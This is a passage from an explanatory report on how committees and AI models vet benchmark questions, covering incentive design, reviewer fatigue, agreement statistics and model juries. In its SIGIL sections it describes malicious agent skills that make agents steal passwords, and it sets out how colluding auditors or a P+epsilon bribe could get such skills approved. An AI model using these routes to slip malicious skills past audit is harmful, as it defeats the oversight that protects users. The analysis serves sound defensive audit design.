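| A flaw | Reject | 0.36 | 2.27 |
| A flaw | Accept | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| No flaw | Reject | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| No flaw | Accept | 0.88 | 1.05 |

With the new payments, reviewers who don't collude earn most by reporting what they saw, but they could earn more by colluding. Honest reviewers earn 1.24 per question on average. If all reviewers agreed to reject every question with an odd code number and accept the rest, half of their votes would be rejections. Even if the organiser adjusted the payments for this, every vote would match another reviewer's and earn 2. Peer prediction also can't distinguish honest agreement from an error that reviewers share because of similar training. Paying for correct verdicts on planted questions, whose faults the organiser already knows, avoids both problems as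 long as reviewers can't recognise the planted ones.

### SIGIL: deposits and penalties

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGIL, a system for checking skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that AI agents can load. A malicious skill can make an agent steal passwords, for example, so an audit committee has to approve each skill first. SIGIL gives committee members a financial incentive to agree with each other.

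A developer submits a skill and pays a fee that funds the audit. Auditors put down a deposit to claim the case, and the audit begins once at least five have done so. Each auditor examines the skill by any method they like and votes safe or unsafe, or abstains. Each vote counts in proportion to the auditor's reputation, which starts at 100 and can reach 1,000. The skill passes if "safe" gets at least 60% of the weight.

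Auditors on the winning side earn up to one unit of pay, depending on their reputation, and those on the losing side forfeit two units. At full reputation, an auditor has to agree with the verdict more than two thirds of the time to make money. A newcomer earns only a tenth of a unit for a winning vote, so must at first agree about 95% of the time. This high threshold deters people from opening many new accounts, but it may also drive away honest newcomers who specialise in difficult cases.

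Shen and colleagues analyse one auditor's choice when the other 19 in the pool vote truthfully. The auditor then wins the vote and earns the reward by voting truthfully, but loses and pays the penalty by voting falsely. They assume that any bribe is smaller than the penalty, so the auditor does best by voting truthfully.

This proves only that one person can't profit by cheating alone. If most of a panel is going to approve a malicious skill, the same rules reward auditors who approve it and penalize those who honestly reject it. Suppose three of five equally reputable auditors, all with full reputations, approve a malicious skill. Each earns one unit, and the two honest dissenters lose two each. If the decision is later reversed because someone proves the skill malicious, the three approvers lose two units each, and the dissenters share 40% of those six units, or 1.2 each. Overall, each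 approver loses one unit and each dissenter loses 0.8. If four approve, a lone dissenter would collect 3.2 units after a reversal. If only money counts, a fifth auditor who expects the other four to approve does better by joining them unless the chance of a later reversal is above about 58%. Reputation points, which approvers lose and dissenters gain after a reversal, lower that figure by an unknown amount.

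In a simulation of 600 rounds, honest auditors' balances grew from 100 to 189 units while the worst cheats lost everything. But only 5 of the 20 auditors were dishonest, so honest ones usually won the vote. The committee's reported accuracy of 97.6% comes from six automated checking methods with equal votes, so it does not measure whether deposits keep people honest. SIGIL also lets auditors choose which cases they review. Five colluders who know when an accomplice will submit a skill could take all five places before anyone else responds. A random draw would prevent this.

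### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The assumption that bribes are smaller than the penalty is also weaker than it looks, because a briber can promise a large sum and owe it only if the committee decides against the briber. Cryptocurrency researchers call this the P + epsilon attack.

Suppose a panel of five uses SIGIL's payments at full reputation, and a briber wants the panel to accept a bad question. The briber promises 3.5 units to anyone who votes to accept it and is outvoted.

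| Reviewer's vote | If the majority accepts | If the majority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | earns 1 | loses 2, gets 3.5 from the briber: 1.5 in total |
| Reject | loses 2 | earns 1 |

A reviewer earns more by accepting, whatever the others do. If all five accept for this reason, the question passes and the briber pays nothing. If the attack fails, at most two reviewers voted to accept, so the briber pays at most 7 units. Reviewers have to trust the briber's promise, but the briber can lock the money in a program that pays out automatically.

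The attack works mainly because reviewers are penalized for voting with the minority. If they earn a flat fee instead, a reviewer who expects the question to pass loses nothing by voting honestly. A good chance of a later re-audit also weakens the attack, because the briber then has to cover reviewers' penalties even when the bribe succeeds.

### Hiding the votes and the voters

A briber has to know how reviewers voted. In SIGIL, votes are public and named. A secret ballot makes votes hard to buy because a reviewer can take the money and still vote honestly. However, a unanimous result reveals every vote, and a reviewer can prove their vote with a photograph of the screen or an agreed phrase in their written reasons. Letting reviewers change their votes until the deadline makes a photograph less convincing. The organiser still needs the individual votes to estimate each reviewer's error rates,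 so a secret ballot protects against outsiders but not against a corrupt organiser.

Commit-then-reveal voting is for reviewers who don't trust the organiser to keep early votes hidden. Each reviewer combines their vote with a long random number, puts both through a hash function and publishes the resulting hash. Without the random number, an outsider could calculate the hashes of "accept" and "reject" and see which one matched. Once all the hashes are published, the reviewers reveal their votes and random numbers, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that nobody has changed a vote.

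This prevents copying, but colluders can still agree on their votes beforehand. A reviewer who sees the other votes first can also refuse to reveal their own, so the rules need a penalty for not revealing a vote. Worst of all, revealed votes let a briber check how a reviewer voted, which a secret ballot would prevent. A committee more worried about bribery than about a dishonest organiser is probably better off with a secret ballot.

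Hiding who sits on a panel makes it harder to find the people to bribe. ICLR's reviewers were anonymous until a software bug exposed them. Panel members can also identify themselves to a briber, even if the draw reveals nothing. Short deadlines leave less time for such contact, and the organiser can keep spare reviewers ready to replace a panel whose names leak.

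## What do fatigue and disagreement do to the verdicts?

Honest reviewers also approve flawed questions, because they get tired or stop expecting to find anything wrong. They disagree with each other too, and a vote settles some kinds of disagreement much better than others.

### Attention over a long session

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of how well people keep watch. Volunteers watched for brief signals, and the longer they watched, the less likely they were to notice one. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research since then in *The vigilance decrement*. The drop in detection typically comes within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

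The cause of the decline is still unsettled, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research*. People may get worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may only become more reluctant to report one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) cites researchers who think reluctance explains much of the decline.

Reluctance to reject questions could let many more flawed ones through, even if reviewers remain just as able to tell flawed questions from sound ones. The reviewer in the earlier examples catches 70% of flaws and passes 90% of sound questions. In the standard model, each question looks more or less suspicious, and the reviewer rejects everything above some threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and flawed questions, these rates imply that the two curves are 1.81 standard deviations apart. If the reviewer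 then raises the threshold until they reject only 5% of sound questions instead of 10%, they catch only 56% of flaws. A majority of three such reviewers lets through 40% of flawed questions instead of 22%.

The decline may well be smaller on a committee, because an audit question stays on the screen until the reviewer finishes it, whereas Mackworth's signals lasted a moment.

People who approve an AI agent's requests all day have a job more like a committee member's. In 2025 Anthropic gave its programming agent, Claude Code, a closed-off area (a sandbox) where it can act without asking permission. This was partly to reduce "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use. This is evidence that a developer was concerned about fatigue, but it doesn't measure how many bad requests tired people had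 approved.

### Rare flaws

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. The researchers attributed the difference to people giving up each search sooner after many pictures without a tool.

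In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, but let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed in 2005 | Missed in 2007, no corrections | Missed in 2007, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% (2% in 2007) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

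Many of the volunteers had evidently seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. An undo button is therefore an easy precaution to add to reviewing software. It probably won't solve the problem, because these searches took less than three seconds on average. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites later work in which letting people correct their answers didn't help with harder searches. It also cites a finding that when one searcher misses a rare target, a second one tends to miss it too, which bears directly on redundancy.

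The best evidence from real work that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the ordinary workload. The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, though radiologists seem unlikely to be more careless with apparently real patients. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the search was fairly easy.

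Some types of flaw are also rarer than others. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A committee that often sees wrong keys might stay alert to them and still overlook a real person's phone number, which turns up once in a thousand questions.

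All of these people were searching pictures. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on people checking test questions, a task that takes more thought and less scanning. If the 2005 figures carried over, automatic filters would make reviewers less careful by removing most of the flaws first. The filters would still be worth having. If 1,000 questions contain 100 flaws, a reviewer who misses 16% of the flaws lets 16 through. If a filter first cuts the flaws to 10 and the reviewer then misses 30%, 3 get through.

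### The judges who needed lunch

The most famous evidence on tired decision-makers is much weaker than its reputation. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges, whose days were divided into three sessions by two meal breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session and recovered after the break. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easiest decision, which was to keep the prisoner in prison.

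But the cases did not come in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and won parole much less often than prisoners with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed with simulations that sensible time management could produce part of the effect. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes and refusals about 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session mostly with refusals.

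A committee can avoid this dispute because the organiser controls the order of the questions. If each reviewer's queue is random, flawed questions are equally common on average at the start and end of a session, so a falling rejection rate must come from a change in the reviewers. With 2,500 reviews from the start of sessions and 2,500 from the end, a fall from 16% to 12% would be about four standard errors, too large to be chance. Accepting is probably the easier decision for a tired reviewer, since most questions are sound and a rejection needs a written reason.

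### Breaks, shuffled queues and planted flaws

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance. A member with 250 ten-minute reviews would need 83 half-hour sessions, which would take about four months at one per working day. To finish sooner, an organiser would need a larger pool or several sessions a day.

A committee could also give its members the same questions in different orders, so that they aren't all tired on the same ones. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in breast screening in England, where two people read each mammogram. In half of the batches, the second reader read the cases in reverse order. The trial covered nearly 1.2 million women, and the cancer detection rate was practically the same either way (0.88% and 0.87%).

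A simple calculation makes that result less surprising. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of flaws when fresh and 40% when tired, and are tired half of the time. If all three members of a panel are tired on the same questions, their majority verdict misses 22.8% of flaws. If they are tired on different ones, it misses 21.6%. Shuffling takes no extra work, so an organiser may as well do it, but it won't help a tired panel much. The typical batch in the trial also had only about 35 cases, which may be too few for much fatigue to build up.

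Planting known flaws in the queue has better support. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with volunteers who searched for rare letters. Every planted picture contained a target, and the volunteers saw where it was right after they answered. In the third experiment, a quarter of the pictures were planted, and the volunteers found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, without significantly more false alarms.

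The benefit was narrow, however. In the second experiment, volunteers looked for both a T and an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, volunteers got no better at finding the other. An organiser who plants only wrong keys should therefore not expect reviewers to notice more privacy violations or faulty scoring rules.

Planted questions take up time that could go to a second reviewer. Chen and Howe held the workload constant and compared having two people check every image with having one person check every image plus many planted targets. In their more realistic experiment, the planted targets led people to report more real targets and more false ones, while their ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same. This suggests that planting mostly lowers the threshold for reporting something. That is useful if reviewers have become too reluctant to reject, but it is not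 a good reason to drop the second reviewer.

Planted questions also measure how well each reviewer catches flaws. If 25 of a reviewer's 250 questions contain planted flaws, the organiser can estimate their catch rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, much like in the qualifying test. That is precise enough to notice someone who has stopped reading, but not to rank two good reviewers. Combining the results of 200 reviewers would give the average catch rate to within about a percentage point, and the organiser could use it to estimate how many real flaws reviewers missed. The planted flaws have to look like real ones. Evans and colleagues, who suggest planted cases as a routine quality check, report that no radiologist recognised the ones they planted in the normal workload.

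### Slips, ambiguity and values

Rested, alert reviewers still disagree sometimes. One may make a slip, such as misreading a minus sign. The question may also be ambiguous, so that one reviewer takes "the largest city" to mean the city with the most people and another takes it to mean the one with the most land. If one reviewer thinks a joke about a religion is harmless and another thinks it is cruel, they may agree on every fact but differ in their values.

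Majority voting corrects careless mistakes, such as misreading a sign, because two reviewers are unlikely to make the same one. It works badly when a question is ambiguous, because two reviewers who take the obvious reading will outvote a third who noticed another, and the model may take that other reading too. In such cases the disagreement is evidence that the question is faulty, so the organiser should send it back for rewording.

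When reviewers' values differ, a small panel's verdict depends on who is on it. If 30% of the pool would object to a question, a majority of three objects 21.6% of the time, and two separately drawn panels reach opposite verdicts 34% of the time. If 45% would object, the two panels reach opposite verdicts 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were a coin toss. Larger panels give more stable verdicts, but only because they follow the pool's majority more reliably.

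Those differences can follow group lines. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to rate the toxicity of online posts. Raters who were more conservative, or who agreed more with racist statements, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Pools of raters with different leanings would therefore produce tests with different standards for what is "safe".

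To study such differences, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset*, in which 123 people from varied backgrounds judged the safety of each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. With that many ratings, researchers can see whether one group objects to a conversation that most people accept. A panel of three or five can't show this, so an organiser would have to define in the rubric what counts as offensive, or collect far more ratings on the questions where values matter.

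### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much the verdict on a research paper depends on which reviewers happen to get it. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 papers to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. They agreed on the other 123, accepting 22 and rejecting 101.

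The overall disagreement rate of 26% understates how much the committees disagreed about the accepted papers. Each committee accepted about 43 or 44 papers, and the other rejected half of those. If they had accepted the same number at random, they would have disagreed on about 39% of all papers, so reviewing reduced disagreement by only a third compared with chance.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023).

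Panels should agree more often on audit questions than on papers, because an answer key is usually right or wrong, whereas papers compete for limited places and differ by degrees. Even so, many rejections would depend on which panel judged the question. If two majority panels of three, with the usual reviewers, judged the same 1,000 questions, 100 of them flawed, they would disagree on only 8% of the questions. But the first panel would reject about 104, and the second would accept 40% of those. An organiser can measure this disagreement with little extra reviewing by sending a random twentieth of the questions to a second panel without telling anyone.

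### Why 97.3% agreement can mean very little

Test-makers usually report how often their reviewers agreed. When flaws are rare, that number is high almost automatically, since two people who accept every question without reading it will agree 100% of the time. Statisticians therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

In BenchBench, for example, the project in which models wrote whole tests, Zheng and colleagues had two people check a sample of the questions for fatal flaws. The two agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions they both rated. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.32.

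The published figures are enough to see why. Agreement on 97.3% of 146 questions means that the raters split on 4. At least one of them flagged 5 questions, so they must have flagged just 1 together. That makes 4 + 2 = 6 flags among 292 ratings, and 286 ratings without a flag. The observed disagreement is

4 / 146 = 0.0274

The expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings drawn at random from all 292 differ:

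(2 × 6 × 286) / (292 × 291) = 0.0404

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the two:

1 − 0.0274 / 0.0404 = 0.32

So the raters disagreed about two thirds as often as they would have if they had placed their six flags at random. The result is also fragile. If they had flagged the same five questions between them but shared two, alpha would have been 0.56. If they had shared none, it would have been −0.01. In both cases, raw agreement would have stayed within a percentage point of 97.3%.

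The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both raters missed. If each flagged three questions and all the flags were right, each rater found only one of the three flaws that the other found, which suggests a catch rate of about a third. If their errors were also independent, the sample would contain about nine flawed questions rather than the five they flagged between them. With a single shared flag, this estimate is little better than a guess, but it is worrying that both raters may have missed several flawed questions.

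The raters also scored each question from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the lowest alpha was −0.88, for ambiguity. If one rater gave every question a 5 and the other gave every question a 4, alpha would be about −1, even though the raters would differ only in how strictly they score. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low values to such differences and to scores bunched near the top of the scale, so they rely on the yes-or-no flag instead.

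An audit from November 2026 contains an even more extreme case. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tests whether models stick to correct answers under pressure, using factual questions with model-generated paraphrases and wrong answers. Two of the three researchers checked 690 items on twelve points.

| Point checked | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
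| Safe and well formed | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.999 |
| Unambiguous single answer | 77.0% | about 0 | 0.743 |
| Inference probe valid | 67.7% | 0.397 | 0.573 |

Cohen's kappa also measures agreement beyond chance. On "safe and well formed", the raters must have disagreed on exactly one of 690 items, with one rater approving everything and the other objecting once. Chance alone would produce the same agreement. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, so it stays high when nearly every rating is the same. Both numbers are correct. The AC1 shows that the raters agreed that practically everything was safe, and the kappa shows that their ratings contain no evidence that they could recognise an unsafe item.Adding known unsafe items to the set is the only way to test whether they could.

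Ambiguity was the more serious problem. The raters disagreed about whether some 159 items were ambiguous, and their agreement was no better than chance. They agreed noticeably more than chance would predict on whether the inference probe was valid, even though their raw agreement was lower. After they resolved their disagreements and corrected a few labels, only 457 of the 690 items were usable.

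It helps to calculate agreement separately for each rubric question. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) demonstrate this with invented data for three reviewers in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*. Kappa was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another, which points to bad wording in the second question rather than careless reviewers.

### Should reviewers talk before they vote?

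When one reviewer finds an error in the key, telling the others seems likely to improve the verdicts. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) built *Cicero*, a system where crowdworkers who disagreed argued in pairs by text. When workers judged whether a sentence stated a certain fact, discussion raised their average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

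Discussion can also produce agreement without accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let people see each other's estimates of factual quantities. The estimates moved closer together and people became more confident, but the group's answer did not improve.

Grant review panels are the closest comparison to a review committee. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*, had four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health judge the same applications. After discussion, the members of each panel agreed more with one another, but the four panels agreed less with each other. An organiser who saw only one panel would have thought discussion had made the scores more reliable.

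Discussion seems to help most when someone can point to a fact that the others can check, such as a missing unit or a published correction. It is riskier on matters of taste, where a confident member can sway the others. A sensible compromise is to discuss only the questions that divided the private vote. The organiser still needs the original votes to weight reviewers by skill.

### Checking an answer one already believes

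The answer key itself can also sway reviewers before they talk to anyone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people in Britain 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants said how likely each of two possible answers was, saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

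After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's answers without doing any research. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. One group also received the model's suggestions for what to check, which did not help overall. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

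The participants had some sense of when the model was wrong, since their confidence rose less in those cases. They were also laypeople working on specialist questions, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker in expert judges. But a reviewer working outside their own field is in much the same position when given a plausible answer key and rationale. A five-minute limit like the one on Humanity's Last Exam leaves even less time to find a contradiction.

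This is a strong reason to keep the rubric's first check, in which reviewers answer the question before they see the key. They could also look for the best case against the key, not only for sources that support it. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned a weaker model about similar problems. Those who also read arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who didn't, though neither group beat the model alone.

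### Recording a split verdict

Recording a question only as "accepted" hides whether the vote was two to one or unanimous. The table shows what each possible vote means for the usual 1,000 questions, 100 of them flawed, when three reviewers err independently.

| Votes to accept | Questions | Chance that the question is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 659 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 238 | 8% |
| 1 | 68 | 64% |
| 0 | 35 | 97% |

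Under majority rule, the questions in the first two rows all go into the test, although those in the second row are about twenty times as likely to be flawed. Majority rule also discards every question that only one reviewer accepted, and about a third of those are sound.

The organiser can instead publish the votes with the questions and report scores on the undisputed and disputed questions separately. Suppose reviewers agreed on 850 questions in a test and split on 150. Model A scores 90% on the undisputed questions and 60% on the disputed ones, while model B scores 88% and 75%. B leads overall, by 86.1% to 85.5%, but only because of the disputed questions. B may be better at hard questions, or it may make the same mistakes as the question-writer. Readers who saw only the overall scores wouldn't know that the ranking depends on which explanation is right.

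HLE-Verified did something similar when it left 689 of the exam's questions undecided instead of guessing. This makes the core test smaller, and the test may lose its hardest questions if people disagree most about those. Split questions also need a recorded reason. If one of three reviewers objected because a question had a second reading, a later user knows what to fix, but if the reviewer found it offensive, rewording may never end the disagreement.

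Split votes on safety are the exception. If reviewers disagree about whether a question could help someone build a weapon, it has to be withheld until a specialist decides.

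## Which parts of the review can AI models take over?

AI models don't get tired or bored, and they can read thousands of questions in the time a person needs for a few. An organiser can test many models on the questions and look for odd results, have models judge the questions directly, or let them help a human reviewer who still casts the vote.

### Odd patterns in the answers

A model that does well on a test overall should usually do well on each of its questions. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the question may be flawed. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to choose which questions experts should read.

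Most benchmarks report a single total score, which implicitly assumes that the total captures everything the test reveals about a model's ability. If that is true, and success on one question doesn't itself affect success on another, the chance that a model with ability *θ* passes a question of difficulty *z* is

1/(1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *z*)))

In the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, the chance of passing rises with ability on every question, so results on any two questions should be positively correlated. A question whose results are negatively correlated with the rest is suspect.

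Suppose half of the models are strong and pass 90% of sound questions, and half are weak and pass 40%. A randomly chosen model passes both of two sound questions 48.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% if the results were unrelated. On a question with a wrong key, the strong models mostly give the true answer and match the key only 10% of the time, while the weak ones guess and match it 30% of the time. A randomly chosen model passes both this question and a given sound one 10.5% of the time, compared with 13% if the results were unrelated, so the correlation is negative.

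Truong and colleagues averaged each question's correlations with all the others and gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. Experts reading questions at random would find far fewer. In GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, an earlier review had marked 88 of 997 questions invalid, so a random 50 would contain four or five of them. The new method led an expert to 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had missed.

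Some of these faults are hard to see from the question alone. One GSM8K question asked for a price in dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, the software that converted scanned pages to text had apparently misread a 7 as a 3, which removed the correct option. A safety test used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

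The method can't flag a question that every model fails, because a correlation needs some variation in the results. This gap is serious because more than a quarter of the image-and-text items that all twelve models failed in *MMGist* were defective. The method will also miss a wrong answer key if the strongest models make the same mistake as the question's writer, and it can flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest. It isn't designed to detect dangerous or trivial questions.

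It also needs answers from many different models; Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. A committee would therefore use it to recheck questions already in use, since running a new question on so many models exposes it to many of the companies the test is meant to assess.

A simpler check covers the questions that nearly every model fails. Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) collected bioengineering questions from 22 research groups for *BioEVAL*. The 380 multiple-choice questions passed an expert review in the group that wrote them and then a central quality check. After testing the models, the team picked 40 questions that the models answered most and least accurately and gave them to experts from other groups, who didn't know which were which. The experts flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal, and the team left these out of the results. At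 least 5.5% of the 380 questions had therefore passed the earlier reviews with a fault that later experts thought needed attention. The audit didn't cover the other 340.

### Models as reviewers

A model that reads the question can work before anyone has tried to answer it. For BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues compared models' verdicts with human labels. Their published accuracy scores imply roughly these rates for the best models:

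| What the model looked for | Flaws caught | Sound cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Broken writing rules in AI benchmarks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 67% | 13% |
| Broken writing rules in university exams (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 60% | 12% |
| Options that give away the answer (GPT-5) | 74% | 13% |
| Questions already online (GPT-5 with Google) | 56% | 11% |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The rates are close to those of the hypothetical human reviewer who catches 70% of flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of sound questions. But each writing-rule verdict covers only one of 19 rules. The university exam questions broke a given rule only about 7% of the time, so Gemini would have given each question, on average, about two false flags and fewer than one correct flag. BenchMarker uses the best model for each rule, which should reduce the false flags.

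An organiser could rely on the model verdicts with the highest confidence scores and have people check the rest. Command R, a model that anyone can download, agreed with the human labels only modestly overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38), but kappa was 0.67 on the verdicts to which it gave the highest confidence score.

Models are especially good at finding scoring faults when the questions are easy for them. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions with their answer keys and several models' responses. About 30 of the questions were flawed, nearly all because of the grader. The reported precision was 98%, which would mean that 98% of the questions o1 flagged were flawed. But 30 flawed questions can't produce that figure (29 correct flags out of 30 would be 97%), so 98% may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right.

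A model's error rates also depend on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognise weak research proposals. With the standard instructions, LLaMA-3.3-70B caught only 5.4% of them and passed every sound one. With stricter instructions, it caught 55.6% but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. Anyone who uses a model as a reviewer should therefore test it on questions with known faults, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

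Repairs are harder to hand over to AI models. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix the writing errors in questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error. BenchMarker's judges counted these errors, so some of them may be false alarms.

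### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If one model misses a third of flaws, an organiser may hope that a jury of several will catch most of them. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested juries on database queries, a task related to vetting questions but not the same. The six best of 15 downloadable models judged 492 queries that the six had written. Juries used a veto rule, accepting a query only if every member did. The researchers checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten databases.

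Some single judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios accepted nearly all correct queries and somewhat under 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones.

The improvement is small for the best pairs. The two best judges each accepted at most about 60% of the wrong queries, so if their errors were independent, both would have accepted at most about 36% (0.6 × 0.6). They evidently accepted many of the same wrong queries.

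In *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got 214 wrong. Two other models then read its answers and reasons and gave their own final answers.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected (of 214) | Correct answers spoiled (of 786) | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

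Review by Haiku 4.5 made the results worse than no review. Yet the two reviewers had each answered 803 questions correctly on their own, so a model's test score is a poor guide to how well it reviews.

Working alone, each reviewer got about 20% of the questions wrong. On the questions that Haiku 5.5 got wrong, the two reviewers' final answers were still wrong 54% and 57% of the time. Part of this increase probably comes from reading the draft, and part from questions that are hard for every model or have a wrong answer key.

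In another of Bui and Mai's experiments, two review procedures gave the same answer on 43 of 48 reports about electricity forecasts. Each was right on only eight reports, so they agreed on a wrong answer at least 35 times. Both started from the same draft, but anyone who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would usually have been wrong.

Shared errors do the most damage under a veto rule. Suppose three models each miss 30% of flaws, and when one misses a flaw, each of the others also misses it 54% of the time. Under the simplifying assumption that they all give the same verdict on some questions and judge the rest independently, the jury lets through 12% of flaws, compared with 2.7% if all their errors were independent. Adding more similar models could not bring this below about 10%. Adding one human reviewer who also misses 30% of flaws, but independently of the models, would cut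 it from 12% to 3.6%.

Human reviewers are probably not fully independent of the models, but they do notice different things. In SWE-bench Pro, for instance, engineers found many lenient tests that AI agents had missed. A filter made only of models, like the three that screened LG-Bench, has no people who might catch what the models miss. Combining models didn't help BenchMarker much. The best trio of downloadable models reached a kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.38 for Command R alone.

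### Judgements that nobody can look up

Reviewers also have to decide whether a question is worth asking, which they can't look up in a reference book. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a harder judgement of this kind: which of two AI safety research proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

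The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

The researchers found the task hard too. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or compute to form a considered opinion.

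Vetting a question is mostly easier than judging a research proposal. A reviewer can look up whether the answer key is right or try the scoring rule on a correct response, whereas judging a proposal means predicting how the research will turn out. The part of vetting most like judging a proposal is the rubric's check on whether a point is worth testing, which most of the questions that LG-Bench's experts rejected would have failed. A trivial detail is presumably easier to spot than a weak research idea, but *TASTE* is a reason to keep people on that check until someone has measured how well models do it.

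### Reviewers who quietly ask a chatbot

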